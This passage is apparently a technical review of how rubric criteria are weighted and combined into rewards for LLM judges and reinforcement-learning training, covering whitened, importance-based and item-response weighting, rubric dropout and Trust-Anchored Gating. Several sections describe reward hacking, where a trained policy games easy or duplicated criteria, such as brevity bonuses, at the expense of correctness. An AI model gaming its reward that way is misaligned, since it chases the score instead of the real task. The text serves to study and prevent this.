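Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue that designers should leave similar criteria alone. They prompt a language model to write criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For each role, the model writes three to seven criteria and weights them from 1 (polish) to 3 (core need). A program then pools the lists and deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

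They give two reasons for stopping there. First, using a model to merge criteria adds another judgment, which may be biased. Second, when several roles independently produce similar criteria, their agreement can be a sign that the requirement is important, so merging the criteria may give it too little weight.

The objection about bias applies mainly to rewriting criteria. Splitting a weight among overlapping criteria doesn't change their wording, although someone still has to decide which criteria to group together.

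If a user, a doctor and a teacher each insist that an answer mention side effects, that is some reason to give side effects more weight. But the same language model plays all five roles, so their agreement may reflect that model's habits. Each role has also already stated how important its criterion is, so adding the weights counts that importance again. If two roles each assign a 3, the total is 6, on a scale where 3 means a core need.

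Exact-match deletion also treats agreement inconsistently. It removes one copy when two roles state a requirement in identical words but keeps both when they phrase it differently, so the strongest agreement gets the least extra weight.

Fu and colleagues print a rubric for a question asking for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ. Its nine criteria are worth 25 points in total. Two of them, worth 3 points each, make up 24% of the reward. One rewards acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and the other rewards acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Two more criteria, worth 5 points together, penalise overgeneralising.

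Such emphasis may be right for this question, since pretending to cover thousands of companies would make for a bad answer. If so, the designer can set it explicitly. For example, a block could get the average weight of its members, plus one point if at least three roles proposed it. Agreement would still raise the weight, but by a fixed, visible amount, and a sixth role that repeated the others would not raise it further.

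With GPT-OSS-120B, the multi-role rubrics picked the better response in 74.8% of JudgeBench's difficult response pairs, compared with 67.8% for the best single-viewpoint rubric. Repeating the single-viewpoint method five times with a smaller model did not match the multi-role results, so the benefit of the roles seems to come from more than having extra criteria. However, these comparisons concern where criteria come from and do not show that leaving overlap in place is better than correcting its weight.

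### Filtering overlap while writing the rubric

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, remove overlap as the rubric grows. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes an initial list of criteria.
2. A judge checks every criterion against the eight responses. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too coarse, and the model proposes two narrower ones.
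3. A filter discards criteria that favour the response of a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over that of a stronger one (GPT-4o). Other filters discard criteria that overlap with or contradict existing ones.
4. The loop repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula assigns the weights.

The overlap filter is a language model that answers yes or no. It should answer yes if a new criterion has the same intent as an existing one, is a strict subset or superset of it, or overlaps with it in meaning by at least 70%. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

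A filter that prefers the stronger model's response is a rough guide to quality. Shen and colleagues warn that it can fail where people want caution or brevity, and they recommend switching it off or adjusting it in those cases.

One of their examples shows how the loop can go wrong. A user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, one of which limits the email to 100 words. The final rubric has 30, and only one requires concise language. With equal weights, brevity falls from 14% of the reward to 3%. Most of the others reward more content, including case studies, statistics, a metaphor and a description of the technology.

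The filter also left near-duplicates in this list. Two criteria reward mentioning that a faster website improves search rankings, two reward tailoring the email to the recipient's business, and two reward an analogy or metaphor. Removing those duplicates would help a little but would not restore the weight on brevity. Brevity lost weight because the other side of the trade-off was split into many criteria, each a different requirement.

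### An error bound for a weighted list

Shen and colleagues derive the final weights from a bound on how often a rubric picks the worse of two responses. Each criterion compares the two and votes +1 or −1. Its *edge* μ is how far it tends to vote the right way, so a criterion that is right 70% of the time has an edge of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The rest of each vote is noise, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the noise across criteria. With weights w, the probability of choosing the wrong response is at most

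exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The numerator, (w·μ)², measures how strongly the weighted votes favour the better response. The denominator, wᵀΣw, is the variance of their combined noise. If Σ depends on which response is better, the bound uses the less favourable case. Doubling all the weights leaves the ratio unchanged, so only their proportions matter.

Suppose every criterion has an edge of 0.4, a noise variance of 0.84 and equal weight. With 20 criteria and independent noise, the bound is 15%. If the noise on every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the bound rises to 75%, and increasing the number of criteria to 100 lowers it only to 73%. The bound can be far above the actual error rate, since it is 91% for a single criterion that is wrong 30% of the time. But the small benefit of adding correlated criteria matches the earlier result on averaging copies.

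The ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Computing those weights requires knowing which responses people actually prefer, because otherwise the edges are unknown. Shen and colleagues instead use *whitened uniform* weights,

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)·1

where 1 is a list of ones. Multiplying the votes by Σ^(−1/2) turns them into uncorrelated combinations with equal variance, and the method gives every combination the same weight.

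This choice is provably the best protection against the worst case, assuming that every combination has a non-negative edge but nobody knows which combinations have the largest. The protection is weak. With K criteria, the ratio in the worst case is only 1/K of its best possible value, or 5% for 20 criteria.

Σ is also hard to estimate. The theory concerns noise, which nobody can separate from signal without knowing the right answers. Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from unlabelled data, where criteria also correlate because good responses tend to pass all of them. Whitening then reduces the weight of correctness and clarity when they correlate, even if they do so because both are good guides to quality.

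### Whitening the running example

In the running example, the three thoroughness criteria have pairwise correlations of 0.8, all other correlations are zero, and every score has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix Σ therefore multiplies any equal weighting of the three by 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Whitening gives each thoroughness criterion a weight of 1/√2.6 = 0.62, while correctness and concision keep a weight of 1. Using Σ⁻¹·1 reduces each thoroughness weight further, to 1/2.6 = 0.38.

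| Weights | Each copy | Thoroughness in total | Share of all weight | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Whitened, Σ^(−1/2)·1 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 48% | 60% |
| Inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹·1 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 37% | 37% |
| One weight split three ways | 0.33 | 1 | 33% | 30% |

Whitening reduces the over-counting, but a separate block of three correlated criteria still contributes 60% of the variance, well above the intended third. Each of the five criteria contributes an equal fifth of the variance after whitening, so the block's share depends on how many criteria it contains, however strongly they correlate.

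After whitening, r copies of a criterion with correlation ρ have a total weight of r/√(1 + (r − 1)ρ). This approaches √r as the copies become identical, so nine exact copies would have three times the weight of one criterion. In the running example, the correct, concise response now earns 2 points and the thorough one 1.86, so the ranking is no longer reversed. A fourth thoroughness criterion with the same correlations would reverse it again by raising the thorough response to 2.17 points.

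In the effort model, reweighting reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. With full weight on all three copies, the policy puts 90% of its effort into thoroughness, and correctness falls to 0.32. Whitened weights reduce thoroughness's share of effort to 78% and raise correctness to 0.47. Inverse-covariance weights reduce that share to 57% and raise correctness to 0.65, compared with 0.71 under the weights the designer wanted.

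Whitened weights would be optimal here only if each thoroughness criterion had 1.6 times the edge of correctness. If all five criteria have the same edge, the optimal weights are Σ⁻¹·1. Even those weights are optimal only for predicting which response people prefer, which may differ from what the designer wants. If those people like long answers, accurate predictions of their preferences will favour long answers.

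### Unstable and negative weights

Inverse-covariance weights come closer to the target, but they become less reliable as the overlap between criteria grows. Σ has no inverse if two criteria are exact duplicates, and if they are near-duplicates, small errors in the correlations can change the weights a great deal. Shen and colleagues' bound on errors in the whitening matrix grows as λ^(−3/2), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Raising the correlation between the copies from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers λ from 0.2 to 0.01, which makes this bound about 90 times larger for the same error in Σ.

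Small samples make this worse. When each prompt has its own rubric, a correlation matrix for 20 criteria estimated from only eight responses is not invertible. A standard remedy is to shrink every correlation towards zero, which makes the matrix invertible but brings back some of the over-counting. Shrinking the correlation of 0.8 to 0.64 raises the whitened weight of thoroughness from 1.86 to 1.99.

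Some weights can also become negative. Suppose three unrelated details each appear in half of all responses, and a general criterion, "gives a practical plan", passes when at least two of them are present. The general criterion has a correlation of 0.5 with each detail. The formula Σ⁻¹·1 gives each detail a weight of 2 and the general criterion a weight of −2, so the reward would penalise a response for giving a practical plan. Whitening gives the general criterion a weight of zero. If there are five details and the general criterion passes when at least three are present, whitening also gives it a negative weight, of −0.34.

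Setting negative weights to zero avoids punishing good behaviour, but the remaining weights are then no longer those the formula intended.

If the calculation uses raw covariances, a criterion that passes 95% of the time gets 2.3 times the whitened weight of an equally independent criterion that passes half the time, because it varies less. Using correlations instead removes this effect.

### What whitened weights achieved

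Shen and colleagues tested three sets of weights for the rubrics that their method produced. They used 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses from JudgeBench and 10,200 pairs with human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o judge | PPE, GPT-4o judge | JudgeBench, Llama judge | PPE, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Assigned by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
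| Whitened | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without a rubric, so most of the improvement came from the criteria. Whitening scored 3.3 points higher than equal weights. Its lead over model-assigned weights there is about three pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance. Its 1.1-point lead on PPE amounts to over 100 pairs and is more convincing, as is the fact that the methods rank in the same order in all four columns.

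A test of the stopping rule gives more direct evidence about overlap. When Shen and colleagues let the loop continue until 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but barely changed with whitened weights, from 73.3% to 73.1%. One would expect this if the later criteria mostly repeated the earlier ones. But accuracy with equal weights did not fall steadily as the rejection limit rose, so some of the difference may be noise.

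They also trained two models with these rubrics as rewards. For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the reward rose by about 150 to 160% with whitened weights, but by only 10 to 20% with two earlier kinds of rubric. These percentages are not comparable, because each reward was calculated with a different rubric. For example, an increase from 0.25 to 0.65 is 160%, and an increase from 0.80 to 0.92 is 15%, although the second model satisfies more of its criteria. Reward hacking also raises the reward, so a large gain is not evidence of less hacking.

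Scores on separate benchmarks are more informative. On BiGGen Bench, which tests a range of general abilities, the Qwen model scored 82.8% after training with whitened weights and 81.3% with equal weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.1% and 68.6%. On HealthBench-Hard, whitening led by 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. Both benchmarks also use lists of criteria, so they might reward some of the same behaviors as the training rubrics.

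### Weights from judgments of importance

Whitening does not account for what the criteria are for, so a trivial criterion that correlates with no others keeps its full weight, while an essential one can lose weight because it correlates with others. *Not All Criteria Matter*, by Yang and colleagues, instead uses only importance to assess criteria.

In Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, a language model compares every pair of criteria and picks the one that should count for more. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The preferred criterion should weigh α times as much as the other, where α is a fixed ratio greater than 1, and criteria that tie should weigh the same. The principal eigenvector of the matrix of these ratios gives the weights that fit them best. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by ranking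 A above B, B above C and C above A, the model reviews them once. The mathematics comes from a 1977 method by Thomas Saaty for setting priorities.

Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six benchmarks, keeping the criteria and verdicts the same. Average accuracy was 73.0% with equal weights, 74.7% with whitened weights and 75.7% with importance weights. Importance weights beat whitened weights on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the accuracy of importance weights. However, on average over four of the benchmarks, importance weights still beat whitened weights for every α they tried from 2 upwards.

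They then trained three models on real user prompts with each set of weights. One of their tests, AlpacaEval, measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers, both as a raw rate and adjusted for length. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the untrained model.

| Model | Measure | Equal | Whitened | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Raw win rate | +4.3 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
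| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Adjusted for length | +2.4 | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Raw win rate | +12.5 | +13.8 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Adjusted for length | +3.8 | +6.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Raw win rate | +2.5 | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Adjusted for length | +1.6 | +3.7 | +4.3 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, adjusting for length removes about 70% of the gain from equal weights but only half of the gain from either alternative. This is consistent with equal weights over-rewarding long answers, but it doesn't show that overlap was the reason, since importance weights also reduce the influence of minor criteria that don't overlap with others. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, whitened weights did slightly worse than equal weights for the same model.

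### Why importance does not remove copies

Pairwise comparisons alone cannot correct redundancy, because two identical criteria are equally important. Yang and colleagues prove that equally important criteria get equal weights when the comparisons don't contradict each other. If the model rates all five criteria in the running example as equally important, each gets a fifth of the weight, and the three that measure thoroughness together get three fifths, as before.

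Overlapping criteria can together outweigh correctness even when correctness is ranked above each of them. Suppose correctness is preferred to each of the other four criteria in pairwise comparisons and α is 2. Correctness then gets a third of the weight and each other criterion gets a sixth, so the three thoroughness criteria together get half.

Yang and colleagues partly anticipate this by instructing the model to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement. If the model does so in the running example, it judges correctness and concision each more important than any of the three copies, and thoroughness gets a total share of 3/(3 + 2α). That is 43% for α = 2 and exactly a third for α = 3. With only two copies, thoroughness would get 25% for α = 3. A fixed ratio can correct for only one number of copies, and rubrics contain blocks of many sizes.

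These comparisons work better on blocks of criteria than on individual criteria. The designer groups the criteria, asks which blocks matter more, and splits each block's weight among its members. In the running example, three equally important blocks each get a third of the total weight. Grouping also saves money, because the method needs K(K − 1) queries for K criteria. Grouping a 30-criterion rubric into 15 blocks reduces the number of queries from 870 to 210.

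### Treating criteria as test questions

All the methods so far end in a weighted sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking into account that some questions are harder or more informative than others. In the paper's version, called Rubric Response Theory, the response is the student and the criteria are the questions.

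Each response has an unknown quality z. Criterion k has a difficulty b_k and a discrimination a_k, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The probability of passing is

P(pass) = Φ(a_k(z − b_k))

where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z equals b_k. A small network predicts a_k and b_k from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training verdicts keep updating it. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

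The model combines the verdicts by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the verdicts are independent once quality is known. Copies violate this assumption because identical criteria agree even among responses of the same quality. Three copies of a criterion triple its term in the calculation, so they count as three separate pieces of evidence.

In this version of the running example, every criterion has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With all five criteria, the response that is only thorough gets an estimated quality of +0.19, and the correct, concise one gets −0.19. After the copies are merged, the estimates are −0.28 and +0.28. Merging reverses the ranking, as it does with a weighted sum.

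Learning the discriminations from data could make this worse. If the three copies have a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else correlates, a model with a single quality variable can explain the verdicts perfectly by equating quality with thoroughness. Correctness would then carry no information about quality. Yazdani and colleagues penalise discriminations far from 1 and predict them from text, so the real effect should be smaller. But learning the discriminations still tends to give more weight to criteria that agree, whereas whitening gives them less. Whitening is suitable when criteria agree because they are duplicates, and item response theory is suitable when they agree because they are different signs of general quality.

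Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality explained between 73% and 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts in their own data. Leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more common than chance among the pairs with the most similar wording, but within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar pairs. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling the remaining dependence directly. A simpler fix is to treat each block as one question, scored by the number of its criteria that the response passes.

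The method can also reduce the number of judge calls by selecting the criteria expected to reveal most about quality and updating its estimates after each verdict. Redundancy undermines this selection too. Once the judge has scored one copy of a criterion, the other copies reveal almost nothing new, but the model still estimates that they are informative and may use further calls on them.

In training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria with this reward than with the usual weighted average. Two other models showed no clear difference, and each condition had one training run. The score counts every copy of a criterion, so it cannot be used to detect over-counting. However, on all four datasets, the models trained with this reward wrote responses whose typical length was 11% to 48% below that from ordinary GRPO. Extra weight on thoroughness would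 be expected to make responses longer, so over-counting, if present, did not dominate.

### Weights that ignore clones

A direct test of any weighting method is to add an exact copy of a criterion and see whether the property it rewards gains weight. Voting theorists similarly require that adding a near-identical candidate not change which camp wins an election. The table starts with three equally important criteria, for thoroughness, correctness and concision, and adds copies of the thoroughness criterion.

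| Method | Thoroughness with 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Importance comparisons that all tie | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Whitened weights | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| Inverse-covariance weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One weight per block | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two covariance rows show the limit as the copies become identical, because the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse when copies are exact. Only the last two methods pass. Inverse-covariance weights can be negative or unstable, and block weights depend on how the designer groups the criteria into blocks. With a similarity threshold of 0.62, three criteria with a similarity of 0.61 would together keep 60% of the reward, but with a similarity of 0.63 they would drop to 33%. A slight change in the criteria's wording could therefore nearly halve the weight of the property they measure.

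Dividing each criterion's weight by its total similarity to all criteria, including itself, avoids the jump. Three criteria with starting weights of 1 and pairwise similarities of 0.8 would each get 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.38, the same as with inverse-covariance weights. No weight can become negative as long as no similarity is negative. Exact copies that resemble nothing else on the list together get the weight of one criterion.

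This rule still fails the test when criteria partly overlap. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.5 and C resembles neither. A and B each get 29% of the weight and C gets 43%. Adding an exact copy of A raises A's total to 35% and lowers B to 22%, because B now overlaps with two criteria instead of one. Removing exact duplicates before calculating the similarities prevents this, but near-duplicates still cause almost the same shift.

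Weights based on verdicts also go out of date when training creates new overlap, as with the stock paragraph that mentions both side effects and alternatives. Recalculating the weights during training corrects this, but the reward curve then reflects changes in both the policy and the scoring. A second score with fixed weights, used only for monitoring, keeps checkpoints comparable.

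## Choosing how scores are combined during training

Besides reweighting the scores in a sum, a designer can change the rule that combines them into one reward. Under some rules, repeated criteria do no harm even if nobody has found them. A designer can test a rule by adding an exact copy of a criterion and checking whether a different response then gets the highest reward.

### The copy test

Two hypothetical responses, X and Y, answer the same question. X scores 0.9 for thoroughness, 0.5 for correctness and 0.4 for concision, while Y scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The example uses graded scores because the product and the minimum are identical when every score is 0 or 1. Each column heading gives the number of identical thoroughness criteria.

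| Rule | X (1) | Y (1) | X (3) | Y (3) | Does the winner change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, divided by the number of criteria | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| Strict priority, correctness first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | No |
| Gating on correctness | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.51 | Not for this pair |
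| Standardising each criterion, then adding | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |

Multiplying the scores fails for the same reason as adding them. Three copies of the thoroughness criterion raise its score to the third power, which triples its weight in the logarithm of the product.

Strict priority ranks responses by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. An exact copy of a criterion has no effect if it is placed below the original, because responses that tie on the original also tie on the copy. The drawback is that even a small loss on the top criterion outweighs any improvement on the others. With three yes-or-no criteria, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce this ordering. Doubling the weights in the same way for 30 criteria would give the top one over 500 million times the weight of the bottom one.

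Gating multiplies the correctness score by the average of 1 and the other scores. Response Y wins with either one or three thoroughness criteria because it is much more accurate, but duplicate criteria can still change the ranking of responses that are equally correct. If both responses were fully correct and Y scored 0.9 for concision, Y would win by 0.80 to 0.77 with one thoroughness criterion and lose by 0.68 to 0.82 with three.

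The minimum passes the test, but it rewards progress only on the weakest criterion. Raising Y's correctness from 0.8 to 1 leaves its reward at 0.5. With yes-or-no verdicts, a response earns 1 only if it passes every criterion. If a rubric has 30 criteria and a response passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of responses pass them all. About half the groups of 16 then contain no such response, so GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

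Redundant criteria also leave the minimum unchanged only if they are exact copies. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a thorough response 10% of the time on each of three differently worded thoroughness criteria. If those mistakes are independent, the response passes all three only 73% of the time. Adding reworded criteria therefore makes it harder for a thorough response to get credit under a minimum, whereas under a sum it gives thoroughness more weight.

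### Standardising each criterion

Ordinary GRPO adds the scores and then standardises the total. Two variants, MO-GRPO and GDPO, standardise each criterion within the group first. Li and colleagues give the MO-GRPO advantage of response i as

A_i = Σ_k (s_ki − s̄_k) / σ_k

where s̄_k and σ_k are the group's mean and standard deviation on criterion k. GDPO standardises the sum once more, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. This last step doesn't change the order of the responses.

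Both variants stop a criterion from dominating merely because its scores vary more. They also give more weight to rare successes. If only one response in 16 is correct, it gets 3.87 for correctness, whereas each response gets +1 or −1 on a criterion that half the group passes.

But r copies of a criterion still count r times. Suppose, ignoring concision, that half the responses in the group are thorough but the one correct response is not. With a single thoroughness criterion, the correct response gets 3.87 − 1 = 2.87 and a thorough but wrong one gets 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. With three copies, these become 0.87 and 2.74, so the wrong response scores higher.

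The fix is to average the scores within each block, then standardise the averages. Copies then have no effect, and every block has the same spread. The designer can multiply the standardised averages by block weights if some properties matter more.

### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric Dropout still adds up the criterion scores but leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Yang and colleagues adapted the idea from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network so that it can't depend on any one of them. They aim to stop a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable, and at least three criteria always remain. The judge still scores the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

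Redundant criteria undermine this. If each of three thoroughness criteria has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³). In the rest, at least one still rewards thoroughness. Yang and colleagues instead drop a fixed number of criteria, which lowers the chance of losing all three to 11% when 15 of 30 are dropped. Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, using the text-based blocks described earlier, so the shared signal disappears 50% of the time.

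Neither version would work on the five-criterion running example. Removing all three thoroughness criteria would leave only two, and the rule requires three.

### Noise instead of new weights

On average, dropout does not correct implied weights. Let δ_k be a response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average, and let u = Σ w_k δ_k, which is the response's advantage before division by the standard deviation. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, Yang and colleagues show that

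average of u under dropout = (1 − f) u

variance of u under dropout = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

The first line shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same factor, so three copies of thoroughness still count three times as much as correctness. The same is true of Block Dropout if each block drops out with probability f, since every criterion has the same 1 − f chance of remaining.

The second line shows that the two versions differ in how much the scores vary. If a response has the same δ on all three thoroughness criteria, each with weight 1, and f is 50%, their combined contribution averages 1.5δ in both versions. Its standard deviation is 0.87δ with independent dropout and 1.5δ with Block Dropout. For a criterion without copies, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5δ in either version.

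Relative to its size, the copied signal is therefore less noisy than a unique one under independent dropout, and equally noisy under Block Dropout. If noise slows learning, as Yang and colleagues tentatively suggest, independent dropout slows the learning of a copied property less than that of a unique one. Block Dropout removes this advantage, but the copied property still has triple weight.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this result, because when a step omits the thoroughness criteria, the division magnifies whatever differences remain. In the earlier group of two responses, the thorough but wrong one has an advantage of +1 with all five criteria and −1 after the copies are merged. Ignoring the minimum of three criteria, its advantage averages +0.31 when half the criteria are dropped at random and +0.13 when half the blocks are. In this group, dropout weakens the push towards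 the wrong response but doesn't reverse it.

### What dropout achieved

The table gives gold scores averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column compares the two versions of dropout at a rate of about 50%.

| Domain and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Block minus independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
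| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Independent dropout gained up to 7 points, and Block Dropout added a further 0.8 to 2.8. The rewards on the training prompts hardly changed. At 8 billion parameters, the improvement was largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, for example, the pass rate on criteria requiring comparisons in science answers rose from 41.9% to 55.9%.

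Nearly all these figures come from single runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with each version. Independent dropout scored 26.2 in the earlier run and 23.1 in the later one, while Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The +2.8 in the table comes from the later runs only. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher. Averaged over both pairs, Block Dropout leads by about 0.9 points.

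The 3.1-point spread between two runs of the same method is larger than any of the gains from using blocks. The later run with independent dropout also did no better than training without dropout. Six wins out of six would be fairly good evidence for Block Dropout, but with the earlier medical pair it wins only five, and at least five wins out of six would happen by chance about one time in nine. The larger science gains from dropout itself are harder to attribute to chance.

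Dropout mostly slowed the decline late in training instead of raising the best score. The 8-billion-parameter science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then lost 21.5 points. With a 50% dropout rate, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. A developer who can regularly check the model with a gold judge would gain more from keeping the best checkpoint than from training with dropout to the end. Dropout is more useful when the developer doesn't know when to stop training.

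The effect also depends on the rate. On the larger medical model, rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% raised the score by 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 2.0 points respectively, while 60% lowered it by 0.5. Yang and colleagues suggest that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover every aspect of quality.

### How much signal survives

*Leakage* measures how much of a dropped criterion's signal remains in the reward. For each dropped criterion, Yang and colleagues find the highest correlation between its verdicts and those of any remaining criterion, then average the results. Among criteria whose verdicts varied, leakage was 41% when criteria were dropped independently and 7% when they were dropped in blocks. The 7% is a best case because those blocks were built from the verdicts themselves. The training runs used blocks built from the criteria's wording, and nobody has measured the leakage for those.

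They also report an effective dropout rate, the share of the reward's variation that dropout removes. At a nominal rate of 50%, they measured an effective rate of 20% for independent dropout and estimated about 30% for block dropout. They calculated the estimate by multiplying 50% by one minus a broader leakage figure of 40%. The same formula gives about 12% for independent dropout, whose broader leakage was 77%, rather than the measured 20%, so the two published rates are not directly comparable.

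### Reweighting by disagreement

POW3R does nearly the opposite of dropout. It gives more weight to criteria on which the scores of responses in a group differ, since those do the most to separate good responses from bad ones. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, its gold score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and its overclaim rate was 42.2%, the highest of any run.

They suspect that POW3R concentrates the reward on criteria the policy is just learning to game. Copies could make this worse because they vary together and gain weight together. POW3R multiplies each weight by between 0.67 and 1.5. If three thoroughness criteria were at the upper limit and correctness at the lower, a 3 to 1 ratio of thoroughness weight to correctness weight would become 6.7 to 1.

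The evidence against POW3R is weak. It comes from one run of a variant that recalculates the weights at each step without smoothing, and the 1.2-point deficit is smaller than the gap between the two medical runs with independent dropout.

### Why the easier reward wins

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a bonus for short answers ruined a model's arithmetic, even though brevity and correctness do not overlap. They explain this with a theoretical model that has a primary reward that is hard to earn, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward that is easy to earn, such as brevity. The policy chooses between a shortcut, a serious attempt and a response that earns nothing.

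The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, for brevity, and earns the primary reward, for correctness, with probability η. A serious attempt earns both with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the primary reward with probability ρ, or nothing. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the serious attempt averages 0.91 points for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, or 1.01 in total. The shortcut averages 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 points, which is higher because it is certain to earn the brevity reward.

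Li and colleagues prove that, in this model, GRPO's average update leads to the shortcut from any starting point whenever ρ and η are below 1. This holds for every symmetric rule, meaning one that treats the two rewards alike, as long as earning one reward gives a higher total than earning none and earning more never lowers the total.

Copies change how far ahead the shortcut is. If the reward contains r brevity criteria and s correctness criteria, its average lead is

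(1 − η)(r − sρ)

With one correctness criterion and one brevity criterion, the lead over the serious attempt is 0.09 points. Three copies of the brevity criterion increase it to 1.89. With two copies of correctness and one of brevity, the serious attempt leads by 0.72. In general, for the serious attempt to win, correctness must have more than r/ρ times the weight of a single brevity criterion, where r is the number of brevity criteria and ρ is the probability that a serious attempt succeeds. With three brevity criteria, that threshold is 3.3 times if serious attempts succeed 90% of the time and 10 times if they succeed 30% of the time.

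Under GRPO, even that is not enough on hard prompts. When no response in a group is correct, only brevity varies, and standardising the scores gives it full effect however small its weight. Adding copies of either criterion doesn't help, because every response fails all the correctness copies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the brevity copies. In Li and colleagues' calculations with ρ = 0.3 and η = 0, a policy that initially favoured the shortcut still converged to it when brevity had a thousandth of the weight of correctness.

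### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy is to pay auxiliary rewards only when the primary criterion, called the *anchor*, is satisfied. With P for the anchor's score, A_k for the auxiliary scores and λ_k for their weights, the reward in Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) is

R = P × (1 + Σ λ_k A_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k)

With one auxiliary and λ = 1, a correct, short answer earns 1, a correct, long answer earns 1/2, and any wrong answer earns 0. With these rewards, GRPO's average update in the two-reward model leads to the serious attempt from any starting point, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

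They tested the method on mathematics problems with two kinds of bonus, one for responses under 200 tokens and one for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the percentage of responses that were correct after training.

| Rule | Brevity bonus, 1.7 billion | Brevity bonus, 4 billion | Negative bonus, 1.7 billion | Negative bonus, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
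| Correctness only | 31.0 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Equal sum | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Sum weighted 9 to 1 for correctness | 15.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 49.2 |
| Minimum | 12.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| MO-GRPO | 13.7 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Rubric Dropout | 16.6 | 20.3 | 2.8 | 48.8 |
| TAG | 28.2 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 51.0 |

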